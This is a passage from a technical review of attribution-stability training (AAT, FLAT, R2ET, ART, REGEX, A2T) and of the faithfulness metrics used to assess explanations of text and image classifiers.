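$A(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They use IG as the attribution and the same Pearson-based distance $d$ as in the definition of stability. They call this training AAT. A joint version, AdvAAT, moves the classification loss inside the maximum:

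$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \epsilon} \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big[A(\tilde{x}), A(x)\big] \Big\}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the joint version is ordinary adversarial training.

For AAT, the inner search climbs the attribution distance. It computes the gradient of $d$ with respect to the input, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the ball if it has left it, and stops if the predicted class changes. (The published algorithm starts at $x$ itself, where this distance is zero and has no gradient, so in practice the search needs a small random shift first.)

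An earlier image method, *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), is a special case. It computes IG from the original image to the altered one instead of from a neutral baseline, and penalises the sum of the absolute scores. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in output, so the penalty is never smaller than the size of that change. The method therefore stabilises both predictions and attributions, whereas AAT can stabilise attributions alone.

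The results on images show how far the two can come apart. Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs, and the overlap is the share of top-ranked pixels that stay at the top after an attack on the IG scores:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 99.4% | 12.1% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| MNIST digits, adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
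| MNIST digits, AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MNIST digits, AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet, AAT | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet, AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Ordinary adversarial training provides most of the gain in stability on photographs, but on digits it provides little, and most of the gain comes from the penalty. Like the earlier toy classifier, the AAT models have steady attributions, but an attacker can change almost all of their predictions. AAT can also greatly reduce accuracy. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 73.7%.

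Ivankay and colleagues also trained MNIST networks from seven weight initialisations and attacked their gradient saliency. The overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 for adversarial training and from 0.30 to 0.39 for AAT, so with a single training run per method, either could have scored higher.

### From pixels to words

Most of the computational load comes from second derivatives. IG is built from gradients, so measuring how it changes with the input at each search step requires differentiating a gradient. Updating the parameters requires this again, and the software must keep the intermediate results of the gradient calculation in memory until then. With the settings in *FAR* (up to seven search steps from each of three starting points) and 20 gradients per IG score, the search alone could require differentiating 420 gradients for each update.

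ReLU networks pose a further difficulty because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except where the slope changes abruptly. Ivankay and colleagues instead use the second derivative of a smooth function, with $\beta$ controlling its sharpness. The measured stability of the same MNIST model changed considerably with $\beta$, and at extreme values of $\beta$ the search found no damaging inputs. BERT avoids this problem because its activation function is smooth.

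For text, only the inner search has to change. Once the search has produced an altered sentence, the attribution distance is an ordinary differentiable function of the parameters, and training can proceed as it does for images. The search can use shifted word vectors, but a small ball around a word's vector contains no synonyms. It can instead use real substitute words, which requires no second derivatives to compare candidates but does require a complete attribution for each one. For a 100-word text with five words to replace, five candidates per word and 20 gradients per IG score, this takes 500 gradients before the update. This amount of computation may be why *DARE* has no attribution-trained model for the long discharge summaries of MIMIC-III.

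In one example from *DARE*, a reviewer of the antidepressant Zoloft "didn't feel much better or happier". For the ordinary classifier, replacing "happier" with "anything" reversed many of the IG scores and gave a cosine of −0.32. For the adversarially trained classifier, replacing "happier" with "stronger" gave −0.05. For the attribution-trained classifier, the worst change that Ivankay and colleagues found was from "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", which still gave 0.79. All three classifiers kept full confidence in their prediction.

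### FLAT and the importance of synonyms

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) introduces FLAT, a method for text that requires less computation. Chen and Ji observe that an adversarially trained classifier can label a review and its altered copy correctly for different reasons. In their example, IG assigns the highest attribution to "clever" in the original and to "cinema" in the copy. A classifier that relies on "cinema" is likely to fail on some other review.

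FLAT gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every sentence. During training, a random mask keeps each word with probability $\phi_w$ and blanks it otherwise, so the classifier has to predict from the words that remain. Training minimises

$$L_{pred} + \gamma \sum_{i:\,x_i \ne x'_i} \big|\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}\big|$$

$L_{pred}$ is the classification loss on the masked originals and their adversarial copies, minus a reward for keeping the masks random. The reward pushes each $\phi_w$ towards 0.5 unless the classification loss pulls it elsewhere. The second term covers only the replaced words, and makes a word and its substitute equally important. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and the attack replaces it with "marvelous" at 0.5, the term adds $0.4\gamma$ to the loss. No gradient of a gradient appears anywhere. (REGEX, the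 method of Li and colleagues, also trains on attributions, but pulls attention towards the IG scores.)

Chen and Ji trained an LSTM, a convolutional network, BERT and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) on SST-2, IMDB, AG's News and TREC, a set of questions in six classes. The adversarial copies came from TextFooler or a similar attack called PWWS. The cycle of attack and training ran three to five times, and the ordinary adversarial training they compared it with had the same number of cycles. To measure consistency, they compared the IG scores of test texts and their adversarial copies by Kendall correlation and by the overlap of the top five words, counting synonyms as the same word. The results for BERT under TextFooler were:

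| Dataset | Kendall: ordinary | Kendall: adversarial | Kendall: FLAT | Accuracy under attack: ordinary | Accuracy under attack: adversarial | Accuracy under attack: FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| AG's News | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| TREC | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

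FLAT beat ordinary adversarial training in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack. On average, its Kendall correlation was 0.09 higher and its top-five overlap was 0.06 higher.

The same results also cover ordinary adversarial training, with the matched control that Sinha and colleagues lacked. Compared with training on clean text alone, adversarial training raised the Kendall correlation in 14 combinations, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six, with an average change of 0.001. On AG's News, it made BERT's predictions far more robust to attack but its IG scores less consistent.

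These results measure attribution stability only roughly, because TextFooler and PWWS try to flip the prediction and often succeed. Chen and Ji reduce the problem by comparing the scores for each class separately, but a model whose predictions flip less often should still look more consistent for that reason alone. For the convolutional network on AG's News under PWWS, FLAT raised accuracy under attack from 33% to 71% and the Kendall correlation from 0.56 to 0.91. Having fewer flipped predictions probably explains a good part of that rise in correlation. It cannot explain all of FLAT's effect, because for BERT on TREC under PWWS, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.64 while accuracy under attack rose only from 65% to 68%.

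It is unclear which part of FLAT is responsible for its results. When Chen and Ji removed the penalty on synonyms from an LSTM for SST-2, its accuracy under attack fell from 17.8% to 10.0%, but this ablation covers only accuracy, not the consistency of the attribution scores. FLAT is also limited by giving each word a single importance value, so "great" gets the same value in "a great film" and "a great disappointment".

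### Widening the gaps between features

A ranking changes only if a disturbance is large enough to close the gap between two scores. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, therefore widen the gaps instead of searching for bad inputs. Their method, R2ET, minimises

$$L - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\, \sum_{j > k} \big(I_i - I_j\big) + \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

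where $I_i$ is the gradient score of the feature ranked $i$-th, $k$ is the number of top features to protect and $H$ is the Hessian. They prove that no two features can trade places as long as the shift $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{i,j} \frac{I_i - I_j}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|}$$

with $H_i$ the derivative of $I_i$ with respect to the input. If the gap is 0.3 and the difference between the two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.15. Shrinking the curvature and widening the gap both help, which fits the earlier point that stability depends on curvature relative to the scores. Despite the title, the training isn't quite free: R2ET takes two extra backward passes per update, against about 40 search steps in some adversarial methods.

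There are no results on text. Chen and colleagues used eight datasets of tables, images and graphs. With their training method, 86% of the top 50 pixels on MNIST stayed at the top under attack, compared with 59% for an ordinary model. On ADHD, a set of brain graphs, the share rose from 46% to 72%.

They also tried an adversarial baseline that trains on inputs chosen to scramble the ranking, but uses only the classification loss. It made gradient scores less stable on four datasets, more stable on three and no different on the last. Training on inputs that disturb a model's explanations does not seem to be enough if the loss does not penalise changes in them.

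R2ET has no correct ranking to use as a target. At each step, it discourages changes to the previous step's ranking, so features that ranked highest by chance early in training could stay there.

### Limiting how strongly attention responds

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) presents a regulariser that covers text. It penalises the sensitivity of a Transformer's attention layers. The method calculates an upper bound on the derivative of each number in a layer's output with respect to each number in its input, and adds the sum of these bounds to the loss.

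On IMDB, ART raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 85.3%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. FreeLB reached only 29.0% under the same attack. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, ART raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.8% to 64.5%. An epoch took 4.52 minutes with ART and 4.48 minutes with ordinary training.

All the text results are about predictions. Bouri and colleagues report the sensitivity of attention only for an image classifier, where the total for one layer fell from 833 to 0.04. This shows that training reduced the quantity in the loss, but it is not evidence about saliency, IG or LIME. It also doesn't show that the attention weights are stable. A layer's output is the product of the attention weights and a set of value vectors, so making the value vectors a hundred times smaller would lower every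 bound a hundredfold, even if the attention weights changed as much as before.

### A larger learning rate instead of a penalty

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that plain training can produce stable attributions, provided the learning rate is large. If they are right, all these penalties might be unnecessary.

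In a valley of the loss with curvature $c$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta c$ at each step. If $\eta c$ exceeds 2, the steps overshoot further and further, so training with a large learning rate can settle only where the loss is fairly flat as a function of the parameters. This flatness carries over to the input because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights $W$. Shifting the input by $\delta$ has the same effect on that layer as adding $W\delta x^\top / \|x\|^2$ to the weights, so if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, small changes to the input should barely affect it either.

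Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a larger learning rate leads, on average, to an input Hessian with a smaller largest eigenvalue, under these assumptions:

- Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate and is close to convergence.
- The loss has continuous second derivatives in both the parameters and the inputs.
- A ratio that compares the size of each layer's activations with the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the input does not fall as the learning rate rises.

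The experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch. The sensitivity measure is based on the angle between the gradients before and after an attack, and lower is better. For ResNet50 on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, the larger learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Adversarial training reduced sensitivity to 0.21. For a vision Transformer, sensitivity started lower and fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Explicit penalties on curvature achieved similar stability but made training about four times slower.

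So the stable attributions come from a particular setting, and the default model was the least stable in the comparison. The theorem's assumptions also don't fit most text classifiers, which start from pre-trained weights and usually train for a few epochs at a decreasing learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave pre-trained Transformers to future work. Their result is still a reason to match learning rates when comparing two kinds of training. If the theorem applied to the MIMIC-III models in *DARE*, the ordinary model's much larger learning rate would give it an advantage, and A2T's small gains would be slightly more impressive.

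Attention weights behave differently because they sum to one. They can shift further between tokens in a layer that can put all its weight on one token than in a layer that must keep them nearly equal. A large learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the weights, which allows more concentrated attention that is easier to disturb. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not sum to one, the larger learning rate made attention steadier too, but existing pre-trained weights can't be reused with that change. With ordinary attention, the surest way to get steady weights is to make them nearly uniform, which stops them from showing which tokens matter.

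### Steady scores without steady reasons

This is the main objection to all training on attributions. Scores that stop changing satisfy the penalty, whatever happens to the computation behind them. A classifier with two inputs shows how far this can go. Each input is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3 + 0.01\sin(200\pi x_1)$$

On every real text the output equals $x_2$, so the first word has no influence. But the gradient there is always about (6.28, 0), so gradient saliency is perfectly stable and assigns all the importance to the first word. LIME would reveal the error by deleting words, and so would IG, which gives the first word zero. A ripple that involves both words can mislead IG too, as in the earlier example. Training is unlikely to find exactly this function, but a penalty on changes in the gradient would not discourage it.

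Comparing several attribution methods is a partial test, since there is no obvious reason why a cosmetic fix for one method would work for the others. The evidence for text is fairly encouraging. *DARE* penalised changes in IG, but gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and attention also became steadier. Chen and Ji found similar gains for FLAT with LIME, which uses no gradients. FLAT also changes the classifier's input by multiplying each word vector by the word's importance at prediction time, so a word with an importance of zero cannot affect the prediction. The constraint is weaker for the many words with an importance near 0.5, because later layers can double what they receive.

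However, on Adult, a table of census records, R2ET raised the share of top features that survived an attack from 87.6% to 92.1% for gradient scores, which it trains on, but lowered it from 71.8% to 54.0% for IG. If the basis for the model's predictions had become more stable, IG should not have become so much less stable. Chen and colleagues also report three faithfulness metrics and conclude that R2ET's explanations are faithful.

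Stability can even come from a model that classifies no better than chance. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, the ResNet50 network with the most stable gradients had a sensitivity of 0.00, but its accuracy was only 10% on ten classes. They had replaced its activation functions after training.

A stricter test would include cases where the attribution should change. One could plant two artificial tokens that each determine the same label, as Bastings and colleagues did with single tokens, train with the penalty, and then replace one token with the other. The credit should move to the new token, even if it is at a different place in the sentence. If the model had only learned to produce steady scores, the credit would stay where it was. Bad synonyms make this failure more likely. When the training attack replaces "invasion" with "growth" in a cancer abstract, the penalty trains the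 classifier to keep the attribution steady even if the basis for the prediction has changed, which a reader would want to see.

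## Reported gains in faithfulness after adversarial training

Suppose that nearly every review of *Casablanca* in a training set is positive, and a classifier learns to predict "positive" whenever the title appears. It then labels "Casablanca is a wonderful film" positive because of the first word. An attribution that highlights "wonderful" would satisfy most readers, so it is plausible, but it is not faithful because the classifier hardly used that word. An attribution that highlights "Casablanca" is faithful, although it looks like a mistake. A developer needs the faithful attribution because the plausible one hides the classifier's reliance on the title.

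DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) present *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. They point out that agreement with the marked words cannot establish whether a model relied on them, and they call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. The usual tests are indirect because nobody knows which words BERT relied on.

### Scores from deleting words

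Most tests delete the words that an attribution ranks highest and record how far the model's confidence falls. Yoo and Qi use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K}{K+1}$$

Here $d_k$ is the drop in the model's confidence in the target label after the $k$ top-ranked words are removed, averaged over all test texts. The divisor is $K+1$ because the curve includes a point for the unaltered text.

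With invented confidences for the *Casablanca* classifier and $K = 3$, two rankings give:

| Words deleted | Order: "Casablanca", "wonderful", "film" | Order: "wonderful", "film", "Casablanca" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the first order, confidence falls by 0.36, 0.41 and 0.44, which add up to 1.21. Dividing by 4 gives an AOPC of 0.30. In the second order, it falls by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.44, and the AOPC is 0.12. Both orders eventually delete the same three words, so the faithful ranking scores higher only because it puts the title first.

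DeYoung and colleagues define two related scores for a set $r$ of top-ranked words in a text $x$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the model is given everything except $r$, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when the model is given only $r$, and it should be low. If $r$ is just "Casablanca", comprehensiveness is 0.36, and if the title alone gives a confidence of 0.94, sufficiency is 0.02. If $r$ is "wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.02, and if that word alone gives 0.58, sufficiency is 0.38. AOPC is comprehensiveness averaged over several sizes of $r$, except that it uses a different divisor.

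All three scores depend on how a classifier reacts to texts with missing words, which are not part of ordinary training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. The attribution scores must predict the effect of altering the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. An ordinary BERT classifier fails the second condition for any test that deletes words.

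### A2T and LIME

Yoo and Qi picked 1,000 random test texts from each of three sets of reviews, explained them with LIME at 1,000 samples per text, and computed AOPC with $K = 10$. They compared A2T with ordinary training and with three alternatives. A2T-MLM takes its substitutes from a masked language model. The other two add altered training texts without attacking the model: SSMBA blanks out words and has a language model refill them, and back-translation translates texts into German and back. The scores appear to be in percentage points:

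| Model and dataset | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | SSMBA | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 7.21 | 6.02 |
| BERT, MR | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 32.21 | 0.39 |
| BERT, Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | 10.94 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | −1.09 | −1.01 | −1.13 | −0.43 | −1.06 |

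A2T raised the score in all six comparisons with ordinary training, which is the basis for the claim that it improves interpretability. But the only sizeable gain was 2.96 points, for BERT on IMDB. The next largest was 0.82 points.

Yoo and Qi trained each model from three random seeds, but their table of AOPC scores shows no spread, so the small gains can't be judged directly. A rough calculation suggests caution. If the fall in confidence had a standard deviation of 25 points across texts, an average over 1,000 texts would have a standard error of about 0.8, roughly the size of the gain on MR and twice the gain on Yelp. Using the same texts for both models would reduce the error in the difference, while variation between training runs would add to it. LIME's sampling noise also matters, especially on IMDB, where it uses only 1,000 samples for reviews of well over 200 words.

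The A2T-MLM results don't fit a simple link between robustness and faithfulness. Training with A2T-MLM reduced the success rate of the A2T-MLM attack on BERT from 37.7% to 24.7% on MR and from 47.1% to 27.9% on Yelp, but lowered AOPC on both datasets. The loss on Yelp, 1.64 points, is four times as large as A2T's gain there. On IMDB, both kinds of adversarial training raised BERT's score and both kinds of data augmentation lowered it. This is the best evidence in the table that the attacks themselves helped.

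Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. The back-translation model scored 0.39 on MR, where every other BERT model scored above 32. The model was sound, since its accuracy on MR was 85.65%, slightly above the ordinary model's 85.40%. MR texts are single sentences of about 20 words, so deleting ten words removes half the sentence. Yin and colleagues found that even a random ranking gave BERT a comprehensiveness of 0.202 on SST-2, which has similar sentences, and a LIME ranking should not do far worse.

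The same objection applies to all five RoBERTa models. A fault in the evaluation seems a likelier explanation for their near-zero scores than Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT". For example, if a program ranked words by their support for "positive" in every review, deleting the top words would lower the model's confidence in its predictions for positive reviews and raise it for negative ones, so the average change would be near zero. The published figures aren't detailed enough to determine whether this happened. Either way, gains of 0.08, 0.44 and 0.08 points around a baseline of zero are very weak evidence about faithfulness, so the only useful A2T evidence is from BERT on IMDB. *Robust Infidelity*, a much larger analysis from 2023, found no consistent effect of adversarial training on a related score.

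### REGEX

The main evidence on embedding-space training comes from REGEX, the method of Li and colleagues. They add three things to the ordinary classification loss:

- **Virtual adversarial training**, with the same tiny radius as SMART and a weight of 0.5.
- **A gradient penalty** on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, with a weight of 0.01. The same term also penalises the size of the parameters.
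- **Explanation-guided training**, also with a weight of 0.01. It computes IG scores, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, and pulls the model's attention towards the IG scores on both the full and the masked text.

Li and colleagues compared REGEX with the same BERT model trained on the classification loss alone. They used SST, IMDB, Yelp and three sets of Amazon reviews (digital music, groceries and musical instruments). The one attack they report changes named entities in IMDB reviews, and its success rate fell from 11.7% to 3.2% with REGEX. Training with REGEX takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

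Li and colleagues divide both faithfulness scores by the fall in confidence when every token is erased, and they reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. The paper describes the reference as the text with no token erased, but that would make the divisor zero. If the *Casablanca* classifier's confidence on an empty text is 0.50, the total fall is 0.46. The title then has a comprehensiveness of $0.36/0.46 = 0.78$ and a sufficiency of $1 - 0.02/0.46 = 0.96$, while "wonderful" gets 0.04 and 0.17. They average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

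They tested five attribution methods and a random ranking. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Averaging their printed results over the six datasets, with training and test texts from the same dataset, gives:

| Attribution | Sufficiency: ordinary | Sufficiency: REGEX | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Comprehensiveness: REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
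| Attention | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Scaled attention | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The improvement for DeepLIFT and scaled attention is large on both scores. The 0.24 rise in IG's sufficiency overstates its gain in faithfulness, because the sufficiency of a random ranking also rose by 0.15. A random ranking can't have become more faithful, so its score rose because the REGEX models kept more of their confidence whichever words remained.

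The problem is worst on the Amazon reviews. For musical instruments, REGEX raised the sufficiency of IG from 0.17 to 0.58, but it also raised that of random scores from 0.16 to 0.52. For groceries, IG under REGEX reached 0.52, slightly below the random ranking at 0.55. IG's comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for musical instruments and from 0.25 to 0.17 for groceries. On SST, however, IG's sufficiency rose from 0.41 to 0.49 while the random ranking's dropped from 0.38 to 0.30, so the IG scores became more informative there. The abstract's claim that REGEX improves these metrics "in all settings" is too strong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions in the body of the paper.

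The pattern is similar when models are tested on datasets other than the one used for training. For models trained on SST and tested on IMDB, REGEX raised the comprehensiveness of IG from 0.28 to 0.58, while that of random scores fell from 0.23 to 0.19. For models trained on musical instruments and tested on groceries, the comprehensiveness of IG fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Its sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.58, but that of random scores also rose, from 0.22 to 0.56. DeepLIFT did best, with higher sufficiency in every combination, though its comprehensiveness fell from 0.19 to 0.15 for models trained on digital music and tested on instruments.

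### How much the adversarial part contributes

REGEX changes three things at once, so its overall results can't be credited to adversarial training. Li and colleagues removed the parts in turn, on SST only. With the ordinary model added from their main results, the scores were:

| Additions to ordinary training | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: IG | Sufficiency: DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: IG | Comprehensiveness: DeepLIFT |
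|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Guided training | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Guided + gradient penalty | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Guided + adversarial | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty + adversarial | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

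The table has no row for adversarial training alone, so the nearest comparison is between guided training with and without it. With adversarial training added, comprehensiveness for integrated gradients doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, but sufficiency falls from 0.42 to 0.40. Sufficiency for DeepLIFT falls further, from 0.42 to 0.32.

Li and colleagues found that sufficiency was lower with one of the robustness techniques than with neither. To explain this, they suggest that the two techniques are related, that the results are noisy, and that texts with most tokens missing are too unlike the training data. The results for random scores may also help explain it. Adding adversarial training to guided training lowered their sufficiency from 0.38 to 0.23, so this model performed worse with missing words in general. IG's margin over the random ranking rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for sufficiency and from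 0.08 to 0.21 for comprehensiveness, close to the full method's margins of 0.19 and 0.21. Adding the gradient penalty to guided training instead gave margins of only 0.06 and 0.10.

For IG on SST, virtual adversarial training seems to account for most of the gain. DeepLIFT's margins, however, stay below 0.10 with either technique alone and rise to 0.32 and 0.28 when a model has both. It is not obvious why, since virtual adversarial training with such a small radius also acts mainly on slopes, and the two techniques ought to overlap.

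In the ablation, guided training alone left sufficiency almost unchanged and lowered comprehensiveness. The high scores therefore don't come from guided training by itself, even though its masking of low-ranked tokens resembles the sufficiency test. Its benefit was in accuracy. Without it, the two robustness techniques gave an F1 score of 85.2 on SST, with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 89.7 for the full method and 90.1 for ordinary training.

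All of these results come from one dataset, and the faithfulness scores have no published measure of spread. A difference of 0.02 is probably meaningless, and even 0.10 may not mean much.

Higher scores also don't necessarily mean better explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that scores can be raised without improving explanations, by adding a detector that recognises whether words have been removed from a text and lets the model respond differently when they have. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on whole texts stayed at 58.2. REGEX has no such detector, and the comprehensiveness of its random scores did not rise on average. But the example shows that training can change how a model responds to incomplete texts without changing anything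 a user would see.

### Retrained classifiers and untrained models

Li and colleagues also ran a test called FRESH, which avoids showing a classifier texts unlike its training data. An extractor learns to pick out the words that an attribution ranks highest, and a second classifier trains and predicts using only those words. The extractor kept 20% of the words for SST and the Amazon reviews, 10% for Yelp and 2% for IMDB.

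With DeepLIFT, words chosen by REGEX models gave a higher F1 score than words chosen by ordinary models on all six datasets, by 1.7 points on average. With scaled attention the average gain was 1.1 points, but with plain attention the average score fell by 0.9. Gains were sometimes much larger when the classifier was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. With DeepLIFT, the score of a classifier trained on SST extracts and tested on IMDB extracts rose from 64.0 to 81.1.

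A high FRESH score shows that the selected words contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the original model used them. Plausible attributions can therefore score well even if they are not faithful. For the *Casablanca* classifier, an attribution that always picked words like "wonderful" would do well, because the second classifier could learn sentiment from those words even though the first one ignored them.

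The results for integrated gradients (IG) are unusable. In the REGEX models, IG and gradient times input have identical scores and standard deviations in all 18 combinations of training and test data. Two methods that selected different words would not produce these matches, so either one column is a copy of the other or both come from the same calculation.

Two randomisation tests compare attributions between models. The first compares differently initialised models, and the gain in agreement seen with BERT also appeared with RoBERTa-large, where the average overlap of the top quarter of words rose from 0.40 to 0.54. In the second, Li and colleagues compared each trained model with an untrained one, which has a random classification layer on top of the pre-trained encoder. A faithful attribution should differ between the two, because the untrained model has not learned the task. The average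 overlap was 0.20 for BERT and 0.23 for RoBERTa-large with either kind of training. Both figures are fairly close to the 0.14 expected from random selections, so the attributions do depend on what the model learned. REGEX made no difference on this second test, although the paper reports consistent gains on both.

### Later work and larger models

No test from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare the faithfulness of attributions before and after FreeLB-type training, either for BERT-type encoders or for larger language models. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attempt to combine embedding-space and word-level training, but it reports the separate effect of the adversarial part only on agreement with human rationales, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

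Manna and Sett (2024) used adversarial attacks to test explanation methods rather than to train classifiers. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, they argue that a faithful explanation should respond when an attack succeeds against the model. They tested six explanation methods this way on three text classification datasets and compared the results with those of deletion tests. The experiments were designed to show which explanation method to trust for a given model, and did not test whether training the model differently would improve its explanations.

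Recent work on language models that generate text has improved faithfulness tests more than training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaces top-ranked words with fluent alternatives from another language model instead of deleting them. In one set of results on SST-2, replacing the words ranked highest by gradient saliency flipped the prediction for 67.5% of texts, compared with only 18.5% for integrated gradients (IG). IG was also far from the best method in the REGEX results. Switching to another attribution method may therefore matter more in practice than improving IG scores through adversarial training.

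Large language models can also list the important words themselves when asked. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checks these lists by hiding the words and asking the same model to classify the text again. Faithfulness generally increased with model size, but Mistral 7B was much better than any other model at naming the important words for sentiment, while Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B did very poorly. Because models of the same size differed this much, a comparison of adversarial and ordinary training would have to start from the same pre-trained model.

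*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models directly to give faithful self-explanations. The training explanations are built from the word that an attribution method finds most influential in each text. Errors in the attribution therefore enter the training data, as they do in the guided part of REGEX. The training uses no adversarial examples, so it can't show whether robustness and faithfulness improve together in these models.

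## Whether faithfulness scores can compare two models

The reported gains in faithfulness rest on the unstated premise that if the same attribution method scores higher on model B than on model A, it explains B more faithfully. Deletion tests were designed to compare two attribution methods on one model, where the model responds to missing words in the same way whichever method is being tested. Two models can respond differently to missing words, and that alone can change the score.

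### Two correct explanations with different scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, refute the premise with two linear models of four inputs:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ one at a time, from largest coefficient to smallest, produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mostly on one input. An adversarially trained classifier may well spread its reliance over more words, so that no single swap can flip its prediction. It would then score lower even with perfect attributions.

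Interactions between inputs also affect faithfulness scores. Deleting one of two words changes nothing if the model needs only one of them, but has the same effect as deleting both if the model needs both. In another pair of toy models from the same paper, the best possible score is 0.6 for the model that needs only one word and 0.925 for the model that needs both.

REGEX divides its scores by the fall in confidence when every token is gone, but that doesn't solve the problem, because in the linear example the total fall is 1 for both models. Edin and colleagues instead search for the deletion orders with the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each model and text, and rescale the score:

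$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 for $f_1$ and from 0.35 to 0.90 for $f_2$, so the correct attributions now get 1 in both cases.

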